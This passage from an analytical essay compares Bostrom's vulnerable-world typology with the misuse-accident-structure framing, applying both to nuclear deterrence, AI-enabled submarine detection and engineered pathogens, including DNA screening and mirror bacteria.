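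Bostrom's choice of root causes also depends on what he thinks people can change. He leaves out the wide range of human motives, the last of the three features of the semi-anarchic default condition. He considers four ways to stabilize the world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing and global governance. He thinks the first two have little promise as general solutions. Ending all invention would be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently, and changing motives enough would mean re-engineering human nature. Ćirković, who hopes to shrink the apocalyptic residual, could reasonably call the experiences that produce extremists a root cause instead.

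### Schemes that combine the variables

Other classifications also use variables from both schemes. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, classifies extinction risks by how they start, how they grow to a global scale, and how they reach the last survivors. For risks that people create, the origin depends on how many people it takes to trigger the harm, and on what those people knew and intended. The border between few and many is vague, around a hundred thousand or a million people. The matches with Bostrom's types in this table are inferences.

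| People needed | Harm unforeseen | Harm foreseen but not intended | Harm intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Unseen risk (Type-0) | Accident risk (careless users) | Malicious risk (Type-1) |
| Many | Latent risk (Type-0) | Commons risk (Type-2b) | Conflict risk (Type-2a) |

Careless users fit into this classification. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' examples of accident risk are a nuclear war that starts from a technical fault or human error, and an engineered pathogen that escapes from a laboratory despite precautions. Type-0 splits in two, because a collider needs only a small team while an unnoticed pollutant needs millions of users. Type-2a matches least well. Bostrom would class an AI developer that launches an unsafe system to stay ahead of its rivals as Type-2a, but it would be an accident risk here, since few people are involved and none of them means harm.

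Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count the people needed to cause a disaster, so their scheme, unlike Bostrom's typology, doesn't capture how many people could cause it. They would class the deliberate release of a plague as a malicious risk whether only one expert in the world could make it or any biology student could. Under Bostrom's typology, a release is almost certain only if any student could make the plague.

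Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also express the risk of extinction as a product, p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that a catastrophe starts, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or ends humanity later. If c is 10 per cent, g is 50 per cent and e is 2 per cent, p is one in a thousand. Halving any factor halves p, so they recommend asking which factor people can halve the most times with a given budget. Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of people, comes before the last step, so shelters that keep a few thousand alive would reduce e without removing any of his vulnerabilities.

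Their scheme treats bad global governance as a "risk factor" that can weaken several defences at once, not as a separate kind of origin. Regional wars can do the same by making states less willing to cooperate. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone recommend treating structure in a similar way. This approach avoids having to decide whether a given disaster "is" structural.

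Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, splits up causes further, rating six catastrophic AI risks on seven dimensions. The table shows the ratings for the two risks that differ most: an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and a war that grows out of an AI race.

| Dimension | What it asks | Weapons attack | War from an AI race |
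|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean the harm? | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI do harm by succeeding or by failing? | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Do people, AI systems or both cause it? | Humans | Variable |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or from several interacting? | Single-agent | Variable |
| Linearity | Is the causal path direct, or full of feedback and cascades? | Linear | Non-linear |
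| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved? | Internalized | Externalized |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or a knock-on effect? | First-order | Second-order |

Intent and competency refine the triad's distinction between misuse and accident. Linearity is supposed to capture structure, and Chin notes that people often describe mainly non-linear risks as structural, but non-linearity concerns feedback, while structure concerns incentives. Chin rates environmental harm from AI's energy use as linear, although Krueger uses climate change as his model of a structural risk and Zwetsloot and Dafoe list it among the bad outcomes that can happen without anyone wanting them. Conversely, feedback between trading programs could crash a stock market even if no trader felt pressure to take risks.

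Some of the ratings are hard to defend. A plague can kill strangers on other continents, so its harm is hardly limited to those involved. For gradual loss of control over AI, Chin rates competency and order as variable in the detailed discussion, but as competent and first-order in the summary table. Chin admits that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and the ratings seem to be as well. The seven dimensions describe causes, and none records how many people a technology empowers, so they can't distinguish a weapon that any student could make from one that only a state could make. Polarity comes nearest, but it concerns how many agents interact to produce the harm.

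*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024), a chapter presented at a Cambridge conference in 2016, starts from society's weaknesses. It adapts a formula from disaster studies: risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure. An earthquake is a hazard, buildings that collapse in earthquakes are a vulnerability, and putting them in an earthquake zone creates the exposure. By analogy, the easy bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment would be the hazard, weak policing the vulnerability, and the glass and batteries in every home the exposure. Bostrom uses "vulnerability" for the whole combination.

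Liu, Lauta and Maas sort vulnerabilities by how they came about. The triad's question is similar, but it is about the disaster rather than society. Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Passive ones come from omission, such as the lack of a defence against asteroids or the lack of effective global institutions, which is one of Bostrom's two gaps. Active ones come from negligence, such as the world's dependence on a few staple crops that a single engineered disease could attack. Intentional ones are weaknesses that somebody keeps on purpose, such as flaws in critical software that intelligence agencies leave unrepaired in order to exploit them.

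The intentional list also includes people who want to kill everyone, but they fit badly there because no government keeps them around for a purpose. They fit better under Bostrom's separate variable for motives. The software flaws are harder to fit into his typology, because if states had chosen to preserve them, stronger states would not necessarily repair them.

Liu and colleagues use their formula mainly to argue that even a minor hazard can start a collapse when vulnerability and exposure are high enough. A civilization could therefore deal with every black ball in the urn and still collapse.

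## Nuclear weapons under both classifications

Most of Bostrom's thought experiments change one fact about real nuclear weapons. The real weapons have existed for about eighty years, including some when a first strike might have benefited the attacker, and how closely they fit some of his types has changed over that time.

### Why nuclear weapons are not easy destruction

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are scarce. Bostrom notes that, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or other private actor has ever had a nuclear weapon. Because the material is scarce, very few people are able to build a bomb, which is why the apocalyptic residual has never had the chance to use one. Without this scarcity, preventing an attack would require much more policing.

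A cheap, compact way of enriching uranium would remove most of this barrier, but that alone wouldn't make nuclear weapons a Type-1 vulnerability (easy destruction). If a bomb cost ten million dollars and took a skilled team a year, rich groups such as Aum Shinrikyo could make one, and terrorists might destroy several cities. But by the earlier arithmetic, simple bombs would reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation only if nearly every adult could make one.

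*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) examines the spread of expertise. Powerful simulations, precision manufacturing and specialized engineering are becoming easier to obtain, and language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a country needs to design a bomb and hide the work. For most of the period since the Cold War, international inspectors and national intelligence agencies were likely to detect a secret programme, but that may be changing. A lone extremist can do little with expertise but no fissile material, so governments would gain the most. An increase from nine nuclear states to twenty would raise the number of pairs that could fight each other from 36 to 190. Easier access to expertise would therefore increase the Type-2a danger (from powerful actors) well before it created a Type-1 vulnerability.

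### Before and after secure retaliation

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. It could have attacked without fear of nuclear retaliation, but it couldn't have killed 15 per cent of the world's population, the death toll Bostrom uses to define civilizational devastation. That would have been about 375 million of the world's 2.5 billion people. At 100,000 deaths per bomb, roughly the toll at Hiroshima, it would have taken 3,750 bombs, and in 1950 the United States had only a few hundred.

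History came closest to Type-2a in the years before the mid-1960s. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and within a few years there were hydrogen bombs, like the one in the Castle Bravo test, that were far more powerful than earlier weapons. By about 1960 the American and Soviet arsenals together could have killed hundreds of millions of people. Many of the weapons depended on aircraft at known airfields, so whoever struck first could hope to destroy much of the other side's force. Bostrom reports that American war plans of this period leaned much more towards a pre-emptive strike in any crisis than later plans did.

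Nuclear weapons are still an imperfect example. Even a successful surprise attack would probably have left a few bombers to retaliate, so a first strike was never really safe. The incentive to launch one was strong only in a crisis.

Both superpowers looked for weapons that would survive an attack. The United States briefly kept some of its bombers in the air at all times, but this was very expensive and made an accidental or unauthorized attack more likely. Missiles in hardened silos could also survive, but a state with enough of them to be sure of retaliating might also have enough to destroy its rival's. Submarines largely avoided this problem because an attacker couldn't expect to find them all, and their early missiles were too inaccurate to threaten silos. A state with submarines at sea could wait when a warning was doubtful, and its rival had little to gain by striking first. Nuclear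 strategists widely believe that by the mid-1960s both sides had a reasonably secure ability to retaliate.

That security may have been partly an illusion on the Soviet side. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that the Navy could for a time identify Soviet submarines "by hull number". The Soviet Union had no road-mobile intercontinental missiles, which are harder to hit than those in silos, until 1985.

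Incentives depend on what leaders believe, so if Soviet leaders believed that their submarines were hidden, they had no reason to rush, whatever the Americans knew. The American advantage in tracking submarines is a harder case for the theory, because the United States had it for years and did not attack. But a first strike would also have had to destroy the Soviet silos and bombers, so those years don't show what a government would do if it could strike first safely.

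### Warheads and treaties in 2026

The number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that 12,187 remained in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, including 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft, of which 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The estimate for military stockpiles rose by about 130 in a year.

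These arsenals could still devastate civilization. Killing 15 per cent of today's population directly would require the 4,012 deployed warheads to kill an average of about 300,000 people each. Famine could greatly increase the death toll, and a war that ruined North America, Europe and China might halve world output for a decade even if fewer people died. Powerful actors therefore have the ability that Type-2a requires, but they lack a strong incentive to use it as long as the other side can retaliate.

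Reducing the number of warheads doesn't necessarily weaken the incentive to strike first, because a small arsenal is easier to destroy in one attack. China has about 620 warheads and keeps most of them in storage, away from their launchers. Kristensen and Korda think it may now have deployed up to 34, apparently to strengthen its ability to retaliate. That could make a first strike against China less tempting, but mounting warheads on missiles also creates more opportunities for accidents and for misuse by rogue officers.

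New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted in his *Statement by the Secretary-General* (2026) that the two countries' strategic arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in over half a century. The treaty's declarations of how many weapons each side had deployed also ended, so each government now knows less about the other's arsenal.

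On 19 November 2026, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the leaders set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no plans for arms-control talks. Bostrom's remedy for Type-2a is an authority that can bind states, and for now the nuclear powers are moving further away from that.

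### Four kinds of nuclear war

Strategists often classify nuclear wars by how they start. In a deliberate war, a government decides to attack. In an inadvertent war, neither side wants a nuclear exchange, but each takes steps it considers defensive, and these alarm the other until one side launches. An accidental war starts with a technical fault or a human mistake. An unauthorized war starts with a launch that the legitimate leaders did not order. Writers define these categories slightly differently, especially in how they treat false alarms, which the table lists as accidents. The table's last two columns are inferences from the definitions.

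| Kind of war | Bostrom's types | The triad |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Type-2a, if most governments in that position would be tempted | Misuse, often with structural causes |
| Inadvertent | Type-2a | Structure |
| Accidental | Type-2a, if rivalry led states to accept the risk; otherwise no type | Accident, often with structural causes |
| Unauthorized | Type-1, but only if a great many people could launch | Misuse |

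Bostrom's typology groups the first three kinds of war together when rivalry causes them, while the triad separates them. The triad counts both a president who orders an unprovoked attack and an officer who launches without orders as misuse. Bostrom's typology separates these two cases, because the president's power matters when few people have it and the officer's matters only if many people do.

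Real incidents are harder to classify. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles. It showed only five, which seemed to Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, far too few for a real attack. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls this the most prominent public example of a machine error that nearly caused a nuclear war.

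If the Soviet leaders had received the warning as genuine and launched, the war would have counted as an accident under the triad. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would also ask why a satellite fault could bring two countries so close to war. It could because each side feared losing its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes. The satellites matter much less in Bostrom's typology. The war would fit Type-2a if that fear would have led most governments to launch, and none of his types if most would have waited.

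In September 1980, a technician working in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which pierced the fuel tank of a Titan II. The missile exploded hours later, killing one airman and throwing the warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate. If it had, the explosion would have counted as an accident under the triad. It would have been a local catastrophe, far below Bostrom's threshold, unless somebody had mistaken it for the start of a war.

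A nuclear launch during the August 1991 Soviet coup against Mikhail Gorbachev would have been hard to classify as either deliberate or unauthorized. According to sources that Bostrom cites, the coup's leaders at one point held all three of the "nuclear briefcases" used to order a launch. The classification would have depended on whether they counted as the government.

### Delegated authority

Counting nuclear states understates the number of people who can start a nuclear war. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, says that for much of the Cold War presidents had delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command. Even more officers were physically able to launch without that authority.

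Suppose a thousand officers could launch nuclear weapons. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the chance that at least one of the officers does is about 0.1 per cent. Mistakes are a greater worry. If each officer had one chance in 10,000 per year of launching in the false belief that war had begun, the chance of at least one such launch would be about 10 per cent a year and 63 per cent over a decade. No officer did launch, so the real rate was presumably much lower. Delegation therefore creates a danger from many careless users, which Bostrom's typology does not name, with far fewer officers than it would take to create a Type-1 vulnerability.

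Governments delegate launch authority because they fear that an enemy will kill the leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Perimeter system, also known as the "dead hand", was an extreme response to that fear. Horowitz says that most accounts agree on how it was designed to work, but not on whether it was ever fully deployed. If it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't answer, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to attack. Leaders who trusted such a system had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival. But a fault in the system could have started a nuclear war.

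### How close war came

Historians and strategists disagree widely about how lucky the world was to avoid nuclear war. Bostrom cites an estimate by Carl Lundgren (2013), based on records of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than 50 per cent chance of avoiding it. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Prominent scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think nuclear war was always very unlikely.

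An even chance of war over the 42 years from the first Soviet test to the end of the Soviet Union equals about 1.6 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of war over a century would be about 81 per cent. Bostrom hypothesizes that devastation becomes "extremely likely" but gives no deadline, so whether Lundgren's world counts as vulnerable depends partly on how long the rivalry lasts. It also depends on whether a nuclear war would be large enough to devastate civilization.

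The near misses don't settle the argument, because any estimate based on them has to assume how likely each one was to end in war, which is what the two sides dispute. A supporter of Lundgren can say that a more obedient officer might have been on duty in Petrov's place. A supporter of Waltz can reply that such an officer would only have reported an attack to Moscow, not launched missiles, and that Soviet leaders would also have had strong reasons to doubt the report.

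The absence of nuclear war is evidence for the optimists, but not very strong evidence. Suppose someone in 1949 gave equal weight to two views: that the superpowers had a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war, and that they had a 99 per cent chance. Surviving the Cold War should have reduced that person's confidence in the first view only from 50 per cent to about 34 per cent.

### Could AI expose hidden forces?

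If submarines and mobile launchers kept the Cold War out of Type-2a, a technology that could find them might bring that vulnerability back. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that both could become vulnerable to detection and targeting. Recent work has concentrated on AI. On the 80,000 Hours podcast with Winter-Levy, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to undermine retaliation: destroying all of the rival's weapons, cutting the communications that carry launch orders, or building missile defences good enough to stop any weapons that survived.

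AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. Sonar could pick up sounds, other instruments could detect how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellites could look for tiny wakes on the surface. Winter-Levy thinks this would be extremely difficult. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles and is getting noisier, while submarines are getting quieter. Seawater blocks radar, and the defender can jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least twenty years.

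The attacker also has to find every submarine at the same time. If a country has ten at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of locating each one, independently of the others, the chance of locating all ten is 35 per cent. Raising that to 90 per cent requires a 99 per cent chance for each submarine. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be ruinous.

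In the first-strike game, a state that is certain its rival will be able to retaliate does better by striking first only if the rival's chance of striking is above about 95 per cent. A 35 per cent chance of disarming the rival lowers this threshold to about 78 per cent, a 90 per cent chance lowers it to about 33 per cent, and certainty lowers it to 20 per cent. The danger therefore rises fastest when tracking goes from very good to almost perfect.

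Horowitz has similar doubts about attacks on missiles carried by road vehicles. An attacker would have to track them all across a large country, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. But these objections depend on defenders having time to respond. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike much more feasible. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that governments usually take a very long time to modify strategic weapons, so they might not keep up if AI greatly accelerated an adversary's research. If so, Stefanick's twenty years may be too long, since countermeasures that would work against gradual progress could arrive too late.

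Fear that submarines can be found could also do harm long before anyone can find them all. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the impression that an adversary can locate one's forces might be enough to undermine deterrence. A worried state needs only a suspicion to put its missiles on a more dangerous footing, even if its adversary lacks the near certainty needed to strike safely. Horowitz expects such a state to be more likely to use AI in risky ways than one confident in its ability to retaliate. A government that fears losing quickly might plan to launch on warning or delegate authority in advance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

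Automated early warning would bring its own accident risks. Developers would have to train the algorithm on simulated nuclear attacks because no large set of real ones exists, and an adversary might fool or hack it. Officers who trusted the machine too much would be less likely to doubt its warnings the way Petrov did. But Horowitz points out that an algorithm that recognized launches sooner would give leaders more time to think, and that tired or badly trained people make mistakes too. Drone submarines or aircraft that stay out for months could make retaliation more secure for countries with few weapons, provided their owners kept control of them.

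Kristensen and Korda say that AI already contributes to many nuclear command systems, probably in support work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring rather than in launch decisions. Britain, China, France and the United States have said that they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. This promise addresses accidents in which a machine starts a war, but AI that finds submarines could still put human leaders under pressure to start one.

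### One technology, several classes

Nuclear weapons change class in Bostrom's typology when facts about physics or military technology change, even though the explosion itself stays the same.

| Condition | Bostrom's type | Main effect under the triad |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material is scarce and enough weapons would survive an attack | None, while incentives to strike stay weak | Misuse, accident and structural risk all remain |
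| Almost anybody can make fissile material cheaply | Type-1 | Many more opportunities for misuse |
| An attacker can find every submarine and launcher | Type-2a | Much stronger structural pressure |
| Thousands of officers can each start a war by mistake | No named type | More accident risk |
| A test unexpectedly ignites the atmosphere | Type-0 (hidden danger) | Accident |

Under the triad, a false alarm like Petrov's would be an accident in 1955, 1983 or 2026, and an officer who launched without orders would be misusing a weapon in any of those years. Only the size of each risk changes. Bostrom's label can change with better sonar or cheaper centrifuges, so it has to be given with a date.

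## Engineered pathogens under both classifications

A contagious disease can spread around the world from a single release, so one successful attack with a pathogen capable of killing 15 per cent of humanity could reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Reaching it with simple nuclear bombs, each of which destroys one city, would take more than a thousand successful attacks.

An engineered pathogen is the standard candidate for a Type-1 vulnerability (easy destruction). It need not be easy to make to qualify, because in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" only one small team has to succeed.

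Nobody knows whether such an agent is possible. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million of the world's 1.8 billion people, or just under 3 per cent, so a pathogen would have to kill more than five times that share to reach the threshold. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, calls a cheap technology capable of ending humanity a "recipe for ruin". He considers an engineered virus a plausible candidate but says that nobody yet knows of such a recipe. But he notes that researchers have made a mousepox strain far deadlier than they intended, which killed even vaccinated mice.

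### Two attacks by non-state actors

The religious movement Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence that the apocalyptic residual can include capable scientists. Nielsen recounts that it began in Japan in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated people in their twenties and thirties. Its leaders predicted a war that would kill most of humanity and spare a chosen group. After they failed to win political power in 1990, they set out to start the catastrophe themselves. They had programmes for chemical and biological weapons, and a sheep station in Australia where they hoped to find uranium.

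Aum's nerve gas killed people in two Japanese cities and injured thousands. Its biological attacks are not known to have killed anybody. Under the triad, all of these attacks were misuse, including the ones that failed. The attacks don't fit any of Bostrom's types, because the technology was too hard to use even for a rich group with trained members. If Aum had had a technology as easy to use as the one in "moderately easy bio-doom", it would probably have used it.

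In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had acted alone, using the laboratory's resources. He killed himself in 2008 before any trial, and a panel of the US National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from.

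If the Justice Department was right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, they were misuse by an insider. The attack was far from a Type-1 case, because few people had his training and access and anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person. It also gives reason for caution about Bostrom's idea of screening the specialists who would first have a dangerous technique, because Ivins already worked in a military laboratory with security rules.

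Two attacks in decades is a small number. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports on discussions with scientists from more than 30 Swiss institutes. Most of them thought the risk of biological misuse was very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats, and some named the anthrax letters as the only large-scale misuse of research so far. The record supports them, though biologists may be inclined to think well of their own field. That record is weaker evidence about the future, because it comes from a period when biological attacks were technically difficult.

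### An accident at a weapons plant

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people downwind. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted the military origin in 1992. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, but had kept a large secret programme.

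The release was an accident by the triad's definition, since nobody meant the spores to leave the building. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would also ask why a city of a million people had an anthrax plant. The Soviet Union was in an arms race, and its officials reportedly doubted that the United States had really given up its own biological weapons. Secrecy then made the accident worse, because doctors treated patients without knowing what had happened. Structure therefore explains why the plant existed and part of the harm it did. The plant could also count as misuse, because its purpose was to prepare for mass killing in breach of a treaty.

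The 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak was not a Type-1 case, although it involved a biological weapon. Only a state could have run the plant, and its workers had no wish to destroy anything. The harm also fell far below Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation, which at the time would have been about 650 million deaths.

If the plant had been making a contagious pathogen that could kill a billion people, the same accident could have been an example of Type-2a (powerful actors). Two superpowers that trusted each other would have had no reason to make it, so the disaster would have come from a failure to coordinate, as in the version of "Castle Bravissimo" with a known 1 per cent risk.

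Biologists have their own classification for such cases. *Unmet Expectations*, which reports a survey of life scientists at a large research institution, divides biological risks into biosafety risks (inadvertent release or exposure), biosecurity risks (deliberate harm), and dual-use information risks (published research that makes it easier for others to cause harm). The first two match accident and misuse. The third, instead of structure, concerns the spread of dangerous knowledge, which is close to what Bostrom sorts by. None of the three classes covers the arms race behind Sverdlovsk.

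### Would a state want such a weapon?

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives examples of states using disease in war, including German attacks on animals in the First World War and Japan's use of plague in China in the Second. It also describes Soviet work on agents not previously seen in nature, but reports no evidence that any state programme directly tried to make a weapon that could threaten humanity's existence.

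Contagious weapons probably give governments too little incentive to attack for Type-2a to apply, because the disease can spread back to the attacker. An uncontrolled epidemic would hurt the attacker whatever the rival did, much as secure retaliation does in the first-strike game, so most governments would prefer to wait.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* warns that deterrence could make such weapons more attractive in a less stable world, or after a breakdown of the Biological Weapons Convention. A government with no wish to release a plague might still want its enemies to believe that it would. A country that feared losing its nuclear deterrent, for example because its rival could find its submarines, would have the most reason to think this way. Its laboratories would then have to hold the agent for years, and the agent could escape, as anthrax did from a Soviet military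 facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979.

### Individuals, groups or states

Bostrom's types raise the question of whether the main danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few people with a great many. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson built a model to answer it in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). In the model, an actor who intends harm must pass N independent steps to release a pathogen. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarizes these steps as running from a malicious or misguided intention, through an idea and a design, to a living agent and its release. Sandberg and Nelson assume that an actor's chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. They also assume that power follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare.

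"Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?" (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a series of steps that an actor must complete. In this model, if an attack happened, the culprit would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits. If the steps are not equally hard, the hardest one limits actors most.

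A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one state programme has a 90 per cent chance of passing each step, and each of 10,000 hostile amateurs has a 30 per cent chance. The table gives the expected number of successes if each tries once.

| Steps in the chain | State programme | 10,000 amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 24 |

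With ten steps, the state is about six times as likely to succeed as all the amateurs together. With eight, the amateurs are more likely to succeed, and with five, the state adds little to the total risk. These numbers hold only if all 10,000 amateurs want to do harm. At Bostrom's rate of one person in a million, that would take a population of ten billion, more than the world contains. With fewer amateurs, the chain would have to be shorter before they became more likely to succeed than the state.

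In Bostrom's terms, a long chain leaves only Type-2a vulnerabilities as a concern, while a short one creates a Type-1 vulnerability. Under the triad, a deliberate release would count as misuse whatever the chain's length. In the model, the change can also be abrupt, which fits Bostrom's picture of a black ball better than Hanson's search for a gradual trend.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, objects that one step is far harder than the rest and that new technology does little to make it easier. He concludes that only a malicious and very well-resourced actor could produce an agent with global consequences, which rules out both poorly resourced extremists and accidents by well-meaning scientists. In the table's five-step chain, if one step stops all but one amateur in 10,000, the amateurs' expected successes fall from 24 to less than 0.01.

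Montague says Sandberg and Nelson found that weak actors make up most of the danger, but they found this only for short chains, so the two papers disagree less than he suggests. The classification of engineered pathogens depends on whether the hard step stays hard. If it does, they belong with Type-2a, and Montague is right to prefer watching for large secret programmes over controlling access for everyone who works in biology. Bostrom's proposals, which include licences for amateur biologists, guard against the possibility that the step becomes easier.

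### Whether AI shortens the chain

In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the bioengineer Drew Endy names three obstacles to the misuse of biology: a strong inherited taboo, the difficulty of the work for beginners, and the tacit knowledge behind much laboratory skill, which people can't get from a recipe and have historically learned through something like an apprenticeship. AI wouldn't remove the taboo, but it might weaken the other two obstacles by acting as a tutor.

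Tests of knowledge suggest that AI could help people acquire biological weapons. In 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its collaborators published a test of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists scored about 22 per cent on average on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent. The same year Anthropic ran a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people trying to acquire such weapons.

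Neither test required laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a study that did. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while they attempted a series of basic tasks modelled on work with viruses over several weeks. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the main sequence, compared with about 7 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis estimated that novices with AI were about 1.4 times as successful on a typical task, but the uncertainty ranged from moderately less successful to more than 2.6 times as successful.

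Very few novices in either group succeeded, which sceptics can take as evidence that hands-on skill remains a real barrier, as Endy would expect. Those who worry more can reply that small gains multiply across steps. In the ten-step chain above, raising each amateur's chance per step from 30 to 40 per cent would raise the expected number of successes from 0.06 to about 1, and the trial was too small to exclude a gain of that size. The trial is good evidence that AI had not opened a Type-1 vulnerability by mid-2025, but it is poor evidence about 2027 because developers have since released much stronger models.

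### Checking orders for DNA

Companies sell made-to-order DNA, and checking those orders adds an obstacle to making a pathogen. Bostrom goes further and suggests that a few closely monitored providers could offer DNA synthesis as a service, rather than anybody being able to buy a synthesis machine.

Current practice is looser. Since 2009, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have voluntarily screened their customers and the sequences those customers order. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose legal duties on sellers. SIPRI's *Combating new bioweapon risks* (2026) discusses the act and the new dangers AI brings to biology.

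Screening DNA orders is a remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities and for misuse by people with few resources. If it cut the amateurs' chance of success at one step from 30 to 3 per cent, their expected successes in the five-step chain would fall from 24 to about 2.4. It would hardly slow a state, which can make its own DNA. It also wouldn't prevent an accident like Sverdlovsk or stop honest scientists from ordering something that nobody yet recognizes as dangerous.

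### Mirror bacteria

That last possibility nearly became real with mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life can take two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. All known organisms build their DNA from "right-handed" units and their proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite forms of all these molecules. It could not evolve from existing life, but scientists might one day build one. Some had begun early work towards it, out of curiosity and because mirror molecules may make longer-lasting medicines.

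In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues to stop working toward mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). They argued that immune systems, which recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, might not respond to a mirror bacterium, and that viruses and other natural predators might not keep it in check. They could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Some of the scientists had themselves had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, and most had doubted at first that the risk was serious.

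Before the warning, mirror bacteria came closer to Type-0 (hidden danger) than almost any other case in real science. Responsible people were pursuing a goal that funders in the European Union, the United States and China supported, some of them as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. No extremist was involved, and no rivalry pressured anyone into the work. Better coordination between those funders wouldn't have helped, because they would have agreed to continue.

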